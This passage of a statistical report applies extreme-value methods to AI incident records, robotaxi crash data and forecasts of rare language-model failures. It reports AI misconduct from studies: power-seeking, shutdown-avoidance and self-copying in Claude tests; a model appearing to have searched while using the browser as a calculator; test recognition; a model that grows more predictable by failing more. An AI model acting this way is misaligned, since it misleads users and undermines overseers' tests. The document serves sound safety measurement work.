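The theft from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, is easier to count. Condon (2026) reports in *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance in biggest hack* that hackers took $6.3 billion on 29 October 2026, and that the FBI blamed the North Korean group that stole $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in 2025. The theft was one campaign with one victim, so it counts as one event under the definition above.

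An automatic count could easily misread this loss, because the headline of AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026) gives it in Singapore dollars. The FBI later seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency, and Binance replaced all the missing assets, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. The net loss is therefore at most about $5.1 billion, and it fell on the company rather than its customers. However, the difference between $5.1 billion and $6.3 billion is minor in an extreme-value fit.

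Whether the theft belongs in an AI record matters far more. By Binance's account, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, the hackers prepared the theft by staging a job interview, tampering with software that developers use and exploiting one of Binance's internal AI tools. Hackers can stage a fake job interview without AI, so the theft's link to AI depends on how much the internal tool contributed. A database that accepts any incident involving an AI system would include the theft. One that accepts only losses that wouldn't have happened without AI might leave it out, and outsiders can't tell from a description of the steps whether the theft meets that test.

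Suppose an insurer has a five-year record of 20 AI-related thefts above $1 million, with a fitted tail index of 0.7. The table shows what happens when the insurer adds the Binance theft and refits a single curve.

| | Without Binance | With Binance |
|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 0.70 | 1.08 |
| 100-year loss | $66 million | $690 million |
| Return period of a $6.3 billion loss | 67,000 years | 770 years |
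| Average loss under the fitted curve | Finite | Infinite |

Counting this one theft raises the estimated 100-year loss tenfold and changes the fitted tail from one with a finite average to one with an infinite average. That isn't firm evidence of an infinite average, because with 21 losses the tail index has a standard error of about 0.24. Leaving the theft out makes the estimate look more settled only because it assumes that AI's part in the loss was negligible.

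An insurer unsure whether the theft belongs in the record can weight the two fits by the chance that it does. At even odds, averaging their yearly probabilities gives a 100-year loss of about $340 million. That figure depends on the odds, which are a judgment about causation and can't be estimated from the loss data. A separate regime for thefts from cryptocurrency exchanges would be easier to defend. It would group the Binance theft with the Bybit theft, which was about a quarter as large, and the insurer could estimate the tail from a longer history of such thefts, whether or not they involved AI.

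## Automated-vehicle crashes: an AI record with a measure of exposure

Crash reports for automated vehicles are the AI incident records most like rain gauge records. Companies in the United States must report these crashes to the federal government, and Mengesha and colleagues put vehicle crash filings in their strongest class of evidence, direct measurement. One large operator, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven. Crash counts can mislead without mileage. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, while the number per mile fell.

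### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, issued its Standing General Order on crash reporting in June 2021. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all of the driving under at least some conditions, and Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person stays attentive. The companies named in the order must report a crash if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report crashes under the order.

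NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A vehicle can be involved without touching anything, for example if its braking makes two other cars collide. Companies can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day for failing to report.

The crash-reporting rules have changed several times. The table draws on NHTSA's order, Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and Walters and Watkins's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023).

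| Version | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | 108 companies; reports within 24 hours for some crashes |
| August 2021 | No change of substance |
| May 2023 | Five days to report less serious crashes; new definition of "engaged" |
| June 2025 | Five days for the most severe crashes, monthly reports for the rest; a damage threshold for minor crashes; usually one report per crash instead of one per company |

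Under the current version, companies must report a crash within five days if it involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle had to be towed. Lesser crashes of these systems go into a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, a company reports the crash only if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something. The record therefore no longer includes, for example, a driver backing into a stationary robotaxi and doing $500 of damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that such reports seldom helped the agency's investigations. The agency is keeping the current rules and plans to make them a permanent regulation.

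The 2025 amendment changed which crashes must be reported, which creates a break in the data for an extreme-value estimate. The number of ordinary events recorded would have fallen that June even if nothing had changed on the road. An analyst can avoid most of this break by counting only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment. Some of it remains because the order, as worded, also exempts a crash with a minor injury if nobody went to hospital, another car struck the robotaxi and the damage was below $1,000. There are probably few such cases, since robotaxis carry expensive sensors that even a light impact can damage.

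The probability that a crash gets reported is high for robotaxis, because the company runs the cars and their sensors record nearly everything. It is lower and more variable for Level 2 systems. Most cars with these systems belong to private owners, and NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data can therefore appear to have more crashes. The order doesn't require companies to report their fleet size or the distance their vehicles travel.

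### Miles and crashes at Waymo

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, fills this gap voluntarily. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo itself calculated the rates in the table from its federal crash reports. The counts follow from the percentages and differences it published. The categories overlap, so the same crash can be counted in more than one.

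| Outcome | Waymo crashes, approximate | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 |

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) provides a partial independent check. It describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of redundant records and incidents that were not real crashes. They then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes, from all operators, a person would normally have reported to the police, and kept 22%. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to the 82% that Waymo calculates for its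 longer record. The agreement supports Waymo's classification of crashes, but both calculations rely on mileage from Waymo. The institute could not calculate rates for any other operator.

### A record built from news reports

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well a news-based record of vehicle incidents reflects a mandatory one. They applied methods from disease surveillance to 75 vehicle incidents in the AI Incident Database, dating from July 2014 to February 2025. They corrected the monthly counts for reporting delays, divided them by miles driven where they had the mileage, and used statistical models to sort the months into phases such as "rapid expansion" and "endemic". For comparison, they used the collision reports that California requires from companies testing automated vehicles.

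The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, and the phases matched barely more often than by chance. For example, the robotaxi company Cruise had six to eight collisions a month in the California record before it suspended operations in October 2023, and almost none afterward. The news-based series rose after the suspension because press coverage surged.

Abraham and colleagues report a flat trend in the number of incidents, with a slope of 0.006 per month and a p-value of 0.775. When they weighted incidents by severity, using weights of 1, 3, 10 and 50 for the four levels, the series rose by 0.011 per month with a p-value of 0.078, slightly above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. They suggest that incidents may be becoming more severe even though their frequency has stabilized.

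Both findings look doubtful. The count averages about 0.6 a month, so a slope of 0.006 over 128 months means a rise from roughly 0.2 to 1.0. With the scatter that Abraham and colleagues report, a rise that large should be clearly significant. A second model in the same appendix gives almost exactly the same slope with a p-value of 0.007, so the number of incidents probably did rise. Relative to their averages, the weighted series rose by about 0.8% a month and the plain count by about 1%, so there is no sign that the typical incident became more severe.

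The ratings could hardly have revealed such a change anyway, because 96% of the incidents were rated negligible or minor. None was rated severe, not even the 2016 Tesla Autopilot death or the 2018 death caused by an Uber test car. Abraham and colleagues explain that the field they used rated national-security impact, not physical injury. Three incidents were rated "substantial", the third level. Only one was a crash, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. The others concerned the navigation app Waze during a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance features.

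Dividing the number of incidents by mileage reverses the trend. From December 2020 to November 2024, the database lists 39 incidents, and automated vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California. The rate per mile fell over this period, though not significantly (p = 0.274). However, some of the incidents happened outside California, while the mileage covers only California.

### Blocks of equal mileage

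A calendar year is a poor block for a fleet that grows this fast. Waymo's cumulative mileage rose by 50.7 million miles from the end of March to the end of June 2026, about as many as it drove in 2021–2024 combined. Suppose serious crashes occurred at a constant rate of three per 271.3 million miles. At the average yearly mileage of 2021–2024, one would occur about every 7.2 years. At the pace of spring 2026, which is sixteen times the mileage per year, one would occur about every 0.45 years, even though the risk per mile is the same.

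The solution is to define a block as a fixed distance of $E$ miles. Each combination of operator, city and software generation is a regime $k$, and the severity $x$ is the worst injury in a crash. The MEV formula for regimes that operate side by side then becomes

$$\zeta_E(x)\approx\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\prod_k F_k(x;\theta_{bk})^{n_{bk}},$$

where $B$ is the number of blocks and $n_{bk}$ is the number of crashes of regime $k$ in block $b$. For a year in which the fleet will drive $m$ miles, the return period is

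$$T(x)=\frac{1}{1-\zeta_E(x)^{m/E}},$$

if the blocks are independent and future driving resembles the past. This keeps the estimate of risk per mile separate from the forecast of how much the fleet will drive.

Waymo (2025) lists files that give the miles driven in each location and the federal report number of every crash, so outsiders can carry out some of the steps.

| Step | What the public data allow |
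|---|---|
| List separate crashes | Yes, using NHTSA's identifier for reports of the same crash |
| Form blocks of equal mileage | Approximately, for Waymo, by combining its successive releases |
| Separate operators | Counts for each company, but rates only for Waymo |
| Separate cities | Yes, for Waymo |
| Separate software generations | No, because companies may ask NHTSA to keep the version confidential and Waymo pools its releases |
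| Fit a severity distribution | Only in part, because injuries come in ordered levels |

Choosing a block size involves the same compromise as choosing a window length for rainfall. In Miniussi's tests, short windows worked poorly when they held fewer than about 20 to 25 events each. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a block would need 30 to 37 million miles to contain that many, so Waymo's whole record would supply only seven to nine blocks. The April–June quarter would supply one and a half. That quarter probably had no serious crashes, since Waymo's totals imply three by March and still three by June, although police reports may still be outstanding for some crashes.

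Separating the cities would add little. Injury crashes range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but a standard test on the implied counts gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance could explain the differences. Software generations probably matter more, since Waymo changes its software in every city, but outsiders can't separate them.

Severity is the hardest part to measure, because injuries come in ordinal levels from "minor" to "fatal", like the scores for AI incidents. For crashes between vehicles, Waymo also estimates a better measure, the change in each vehicle's velocity during the impact, which is among the best predictors of injury. But its charts show only that 41% of the crashes it counts involved a change of less than 1 mph. With the individual values, an analyst could fit a parent distribution and estimate how often a much more violent impact would occur.

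Miles are also an imperfect measure of how many people are at risk. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, finds that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. An empty car can still injure people outside it, but it tends to cause fewer injuries than an occupied car in an otherwise identical crash. The severity distribution therefore changes with the share of empty miles, even if the software drives exactly as before.

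### What a record of zero crashes can establish

Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury or death in Los Angeles, where its cars had driven 67.1 million miles by June 2026. This doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If such crashes occur independently at a rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $M$ miles is $e^{-\lambda M}$. The largest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing none satisfies

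$$e^{-\lambda M}=0.05,\qquad \lambda=\frac{\ln 20}{M}\approx\frac{3}{M}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Los Angeles, it gives an upper bound of $3/67.1$, or about 0.045 serious crashes per million miles (one every 22 million miles). Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 0.15 per million miles, which would mean about ten serious crashes over this distance. The data therefore rule out a rate as high as the human one.

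The upper bound is less reassuring as a yearly rate. Waymo drove 15.3 million miles in Los Angeles from April to June 2026, and at that pace the bound allows 2.7 serious crashes a year. A single reclassified case would raise the bound by more than half, to 0.071 per million miles, because the corresponding numerator for one event is 4.7. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths because, it says, it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

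### Faults shared by a whole fleet

Hundreds of millions of miles provide far less information about a fault that affects every car at once than about individual crashes. Most crashes involve only a few people, so the severity of a single crash has a narrow range. Suppose a fleet has four crashes a year that seriously injure at least one person, and that crashes become ten times rarer with each additional person seriously injured. A crash that seriously injures four or more people then has a return period of 250 years.

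Suppose that, once in a ten-year record, a faulty software update causes 30 crashes in one day, each seriously injuring one person. The federal record would list 30 separate crashes, because NHTSA's identifier links reports of the same crash, not crashes with the same cause. The average would rise from four serious crashes a year to seven, and the return period of a four-person crash would fall to about 143 years. Under the fitted curve, a single event with 30 injured people would still seem practically impossible, even though the record contains one. Merging the crashes by their shared fault, as for the Hugging Face break-in, would correct the count but leave only one such event to estimate a tail from.

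Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure for such a fault, because the risk arises each time the company changes its software, however far the cars drive afterwards. If a fleet had gone through 50 updates without a fleet-wide failure, the probability of one could still be as high as about 6% per update by the rule of three. With 12 updates a year, that is about an even chance of at least one failure in any given year. Measuring exposure in years gives a similarly weak result. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and even six years without such a failure would be compatible with a rate of one every two years.

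Existing crashes offer little evidence about this risk. The newsletter Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes in 2025 and judged that the one most clearly Waymo's fault was a mechanical failure in which a wheel came off. Recalls might be more informative, because they concern defects that many vehicles share. CBT News mentions several Waymo recalls. Because a recall can come before anyone is hurt, a list of recalls would help estimate how often shared faults occur, but not how much harm they do.

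A single crash can also shut down a whole fleet. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, causing serious injuries. The rest of the fleet did not crash, but Cruise suspended its entire service and, according to Abraham and colleagues, left the market as a result. In a record of injuries, this is one crash, well within the ordinary range. For an insurer covering lost revenue, it would be the loss of the whole fleet, and the insurer could not have estimated its return period from Cruise's mileage or the injuries in its earlier crashes.

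## Tests of language models: forecasting rare failures before deployment

An unreleased model has no incident record, but its developer can test it with queries. Safety tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send popular models billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in the test may still occur daily after release. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast such failures. The study, led by Anthropic researchers, is the main application of the theory to AI behaviour so far.

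### From a small test to the worst query in a deployment

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that one answer to it shows a given behaviour. This gives every query a number, even if all its sampled answers were harmless. The forecast then takes four steps:

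1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query. The analyst can sample many answers or, if the behaviour is a particular piece of text, read its probability directly from the model.
2. Convert each $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$ but has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. The slope $a$ is negative.
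4. Extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability:

$$\psi_n=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a},\qquad Q(n)=\exp\left(-e^{-\psi_n}\right).$$

$Q(n)$ is a return level with queries in place of years. The highest elicitation probability in a deployment of $n$ queries has about a 63% chance of exceeding $Q(n)$, just as a 100-year flood has about a 63% chance of occurring at least once in a century. The straight line amounts to a GPD for the scores with the tail index fixed at zero.

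Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk from −6 to −4, and under the fitted line each further tenfold step in rarity also multiplies it by two-thirds. One query in 10,000 then has an elicitation probability of at least about 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has at least 1.7%. If users send 100,000 such queries and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one failure is about 12%. A test that took one answer from each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly find no failures.

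Because the line is fitted to only ten points, its slope is uncertain. The usual large-sample formula gives a standard error of about 45%, which in this example could move the 1.7% forecast to anywhere between 0.3% and 6%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model of each. Most experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, because this takes much less computation than sampling answers.

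To study misaligned actions, Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with multiple-choice questions under each of 100,000 generated system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. The questions covered whether the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. In one example, the model chooses between creating new policies for an organization and analyzing the existing ones.

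The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is equivalent to fitting a log-normal distribution to $-\ln p$. In the table, an error of 1 corresponds to a factor of ten, except in the row marked as a difference in probability.

| Forecast | Average error, line through the top ten | Average error, log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
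| Misuse: share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability (difference in probability) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned actions: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities were too small to matter, and the forecast and true probabilities differed by less than 0.02 on average. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when Jones and colleagues extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000.

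The result for misaligned actions is weaker in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no test prompt has pushed the probability above 50%. The average error in those cases was 0.14, against 0.18 for the log-normal fit. In a smaller and more realistic misuse experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error was 0.17, and the forecast was right 75% of the time about whether any query would exceed 50%.

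The tests started from 100 to 1,000 queries and extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extrapolating by six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue, but a slight bend that makes no difference at 90,000 queries could matter a great deal at a billion.

### When the test set lacks a kind of query

The forecasts for misuse were too low only 34% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, explain why. They split the forecast's error, in score units, into parts:

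$$\text{forecast}-\text{actual highest score}=T+C-G+\text{remainder}.$$

$T$ comes from fitting a line to a few top-ranked points. It is positive on average for almost any test and deployment sizes an analyst would choose, so it tends to make the forecast too high, which is the safer error. $C$ depends on how the tail curves. $G$ appears when the deployment contains a rare, failure-prone kind of query that happens to be absent from the test set, and it makes the forecast too low.

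Suppose one query in 20,000 in the earlier example belongs to such a kind, with an elicitation probability of 30%. A test of 1,000 queries has a 95% chance of containing none of these, in which case the analyst would still forecast a 12% chance of a failure. But a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about five, and the true chance of a failure would be about 80%. Rare storms pose the same problem for a Weibull curve fitted to ordinary rain, which cannot predict them.

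Schwarzer and Niekum recreated this problem in a game where a small language model has to keep a password secret. Strongly adversarial prompts made up 0.32% of all prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts had about an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one.

Real failures can be just as concentrated. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that in a set of school mathematics problems that differ only in their numbers, about 82% of one model's failures occurred when one of those numbers had a particular value.

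The bias towards over-prediction did not appear on real prompts either. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the chance that a model's reply began with a word on a blocklist. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they evaluated, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This result covers only one behaviour and one dataset, but it shows that developers can't count on forecasts to overestimate the risk.

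The proposed remedy is to train the model to make the forecast more accurate, by minimizing the forecast's squared error. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold. However, a model can also become predictable by failing more often. In one run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, while the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore blocks training signals that would directly raise a risk score. With that restriction, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. The models tested had at most 8 billion parameters, so it is not yet known whether this works for the largest models.

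### Measuring small probabilities with fewer samples

Jones and colleagues mostly used fixed sentences because sampling takes a lot of computation. Measuring an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 requires tens of thousands of answers for every query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce this number by sampling from an altered, less safe version of the model, in which harmful answers are common. They then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it than the altered one. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

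The brute-force results also show how little can be learned from a single answer. Five small open models were given 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When 10,000 answers were sampled per request, it responded harmfully at least once to 74% of the requests. The corresponding figures for Phi-4 were 1.0% and 27%.

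The elicitation probability also depends on a request's exact wording, so a test needs many wordings of each request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more persuasive, and the probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. In a subset of 100 requests, 100 samples from Llama-3.1-8B included at least one harmful answer for 11% of the original requests, and for 61% when each request used its riskiest wording.

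With these estimates, Angell and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one of $n$ new queries has an elicitation probability above $\tau$:

$$1-F(\tau)^n,$$

where $F(\tau)$ is the share of test queries at or below $\tau$. The predictions were accurate, but the test was an easy one. They divided the rephrased requests at random, 30% for the estimate and 70% for checking, so nearly every request in the checking set had a close relative in the other. The extrapolation was also only a little more than twofold.

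In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the original model with a less safe version in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies with harmful requests, and extrapolate to the original. On one small model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to identify the requests that would eventually succeed. They also note that the regular pattern Jones and colleagues found may reflect the spread of prompts in a dataset more than any property of the model. If so, a forecast made with one set of prompts would not apply to another, even for the same model.

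### Test queries and real queries

All these forecasts assume that the deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't, but Schwarzer and Niekum did. When they drew test prompts only from the mildest type of attack and deployment prompts from the others, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall similarity and still differ by any amount far enough out in the tail. Showing that the test queries resemble real ones on average is therefore not enough to justify a tail forecast.

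A developer with earlier models in use can avoid part of the problem by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes conversations that users had with the previous model, removes everything after a chosen user message, and has the new model write the next reply. An automated grader then counts instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks real traffic.

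Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the change in users' queries from one model to the next mattered less than expected.

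Realistic queries also make it harder for a model to recognize a test and behave differently. A detector based on GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9–100% of conventional test runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated deployments was close to the rate for real conversations.

The simulation counts failures and does not extrapolate, so it provides little information about very rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The main forecasts also leave out business customers, conversations with attached files and the coding agent Codex, which are among the uses where a mistake could do the most damage.

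### How this differs from the metastatistical method

The expression $1-F(\tau)^n$ has the same form as the rainfall calculation, with queries in place of wet days. The method of Jones and colleagues resembles that calculation less closely. It fits its line to ten queries out of as many as 1,000 and discards the rest, as the classical threshold method does. It also uses one distribution for every query, so it has no equivalent of MEV's averaging over years.

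The log-normal comparison is closer to MEV because it fits a parent distribution to all the test scores and calculates the expected maximum of $n$ draws from it. It did worse on most measures and underestimated the highest misuse probability 72% of the time. For these queries, ordinary cases were a poor guide to extreme ones. Another parent distribution might have done better, as the Weibull does for daily rain, but Jones and colleagues tried only the log-normal.

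MEV's treatment of regimes could still help with the missing kinds of query, but only those an analyst can identify. The analyst can test each kind separately and combine the results with the product formula used for cyclone rain, using each kind's expected number of queries as its event count. A kind that makes up one query in 20,000 could then have 500 test queries of its own.

### From behaviour to harm

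The methods differ most in what they measure. Rainfall in millimetres measures severity, while an elicitation probability measures only how likely a query is to produce a behaviour. A query that makes a model rude 90% of the time therefore ranks above one that makes it delete a customer's files 1% of the time.

Test results could still supply one input that a new model lacks, the frequency of failures in each regime. If setting $k$ will receive $N_k$ queries a year and their average elicitation probability is $q_k$, the behaviour should occur about $N_kq_k$ times a year. The yearly number of harms above severity $x$ is then

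$$\lambda(x)=\sum_k N_k\,q_k\,h_k\,[1-F_k(x)],$$

where $h_k$ is the chance that an occurrence causes harm, and $F_k$ is the severity distribution of those harms. For rare harms the return period is about $1/\lambda(x)$ years.

A developer can forecast $N_k$ from past use and estimate $q_k$ from tests. The average is hard to estimate because rare queries account for most of it. In the earlier example, over 90% of the expected failures come from the riskiest one in 1,000 queries.

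Earlier models also help estimate $q_k$. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was better mainly for behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Williams and colleagues also found that rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to system prompts may explain some of this. A new model therefore does not always need a new regime for common misbehaviour, and a model whose instructions change halfway through the year may need two regimes.

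None of these studies measures $h_k$ or $F_k$. Suppose a customer-service agent handles 50 million requests a year and tests show two unauthorized payments per million requests, or 100 a year. If staff miss one in ten of these payments, the company has ten losses a year, and if they miss one in 1,000, it has one loss a decade. This 100-fold range is much wider than the usual error in the tested rate, and the size of each loss is still unknown. The link between test failures and harm is even less direct for dangerous information, because harm also depends on whether the user has the skill, materials and intention to act on it.

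Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, come closest to using a severity scale. They estimate the probability that a model's answer exceeds a given length or degree of repetition, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. Longer answers use more computing power, so length is easy to convert into a monetary cost. But their prompts come from an artificial distribution, and they warn that the results are not estimates of how often such answers occur in deployment.

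For other harms, a company could estimate $h_k$ and $F_k$ by running its test graders on real traffic, as OpenAI does after a release, and matching the flagged conversations with complaints, refunds and claims. It would need to follow up harmless cases as carefully as harmful ones, or $h_k$ would come out too high.

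## A constructed AI incident record: what the method predicts when regimes differ

Nobody knows the true return period of a severe AI incident, so real records can't show how far off an estimate is. Ignaccolo and Marani solved the same problem for rain by simulating rainfall. The incident record in this section, including every rate and probability, is also invented, so the correct answer is known at each step.

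Severity $x$ is the loss divided by the smallest loss that enters the record. If that threshold is $10,000, a severity of 100 means a loss of $1 million. Regime A has 20 incidents a year, and each exceeds severity $x$ with probability $x^{-2}$. Regime B has four a year, and each exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-1}$. A might be chatbots that answer customers' questions, and B might be agents that can make payments. The goal is to find the return period of an incident of severity 100.

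| | Regime A | Regime B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents a year | 20 | 4 |
| Chance that one incident exceeds 100 | $100^{-2}=0.0001$ | $100^{-1}=0.01$ |
| Chance that no incident in a year exceeds 100 | $0.9999^{20}=0.9980$ | $0.99^{4}=0.9606$ |
| Return period with this regime alone | 500 years | 25 years |

### Alternating, simultaneous and merged regimes

If the regimes alternate, so that each year belongs wholly to A or to B, MEV averages the two yearly probabilities:

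$$\zeta(100)=\tfrac12(0.9980+0.9606)=0.9793,\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-0.9793}\approx 48\text{ years}.$$

If both regimes are active every year, the probabilities multiply:

$$\zeta(100)=0.9980\times0.9606=0.9587,\qquad T=\frac{1}{1-0.9587}\approx 24\text{ years}.$$

The return period halves because B now causes incidents every year instead of every other year. AI products mostly operate at the same time, so 24 years is the more relevant answer, and the rest of the example treats it as the true return period.

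Now suppose the record has no regime labels, and the analyst fits one power law to all 24 incidents a year. *Maximum likelihood*, the fitting method in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007), sets the exponent $\alpha$ to the reciprocal of the average logarithm of severity. That average is 0.5 in A and 1 in B, so with a long record

$$\frac1\alpha=\frac{20\times0.5+4\times1}{24}=0.583,\qquad \alpha\approx1.71.$$

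The expected number of losses above 100 is then $24\times100^{-1.71}\approx0.009$ a year, which gives a return period of about 112 years. Five-sixths of the incidents come from A, so A largely determines the fitted exponent, but 95% of the losses above 100 come from B.

A goodness-of-fit test would not detect the problem, just as it could fail to detect rare storms in a rainfall record. The fitted and true cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.02, which is too little to detect with 120 incidents from five years.

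*Power-law distributions in empirical data* notes that power laws often hold only above some minimum value. Raising that minimum helps here, as theory predicts. In an example from *Extreme Value Inference for Heterogeneous Power Law Data*, Einmahl and He (2023) mix observations with tail indices from 0.5 to 1, the same range as in A and B. Far enough into the tail, the mixture has a tail index of 1, that of its heaviest-tailed observations. The table shows how slowly the invented record approaches that limit.

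| Smallest severity in the fit | Expected incidents in five years | Share from B | Fitted exponent | Return period of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 17% | 1.71 | 112 years |
| 5 | 8 | 50% | 1.33 | 34 years |
| 20 | 1.25 | 80% | 1.11 | 24 years |

By the time the estimate is right, the fit has about one incident left to work with.

### What labels can and cannot fix

Regime labels remove this error while discarding much less data, because the analyst can fit A and B separately from the lowest threshold. The labels don't have to be perfect. Filing one of A's incidents under B every year changes the estimate to about 32 years, and filing one of B's four incidents under A instead changes it to about 30. Both are much closer to 24 years than the merged fit's estimate of 112.

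Even with labels, small samples remain a problem. Five years of B contain 20 incidents, so the estimated exponent has a standard error of about 22%. The estimated return period is 9 years if the exponent is one standard error too low and 62 years if it is one standard error too high.

Refitting B's exponent every year makes the MEV estimate worse, because the overestimates of tail probability outweigh the underestimates in the average. With four incidents per fit, the average estimated chance of exceeding 100 is about 0.021 per incident, instead of 0.010, although the median is only about 0.007. In a long record, the MEV return period for A and B together would be about 13 years. A single fit to all 20 of B's incidents lowers the average estimated chance to about 0.013.

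### Reporting that depends on severity

Suppose next that the record contains only a quarter of B's incidents, whatever their size. The analyst sees one a year, and the return period becomes

$$\frac{1}{1-0.9980\times0.99}\approx83\text{ years}.$$

B's fitted exponent stays at 1, because the missing incidents have the same severity distribution as the recorded ones. The analyst can correct the error completely by multiplying B's count by four. If the analyst knows only that the reporting probability lies between 15% and 35%, they can still narrow the return period to between about 15 and 33 years.

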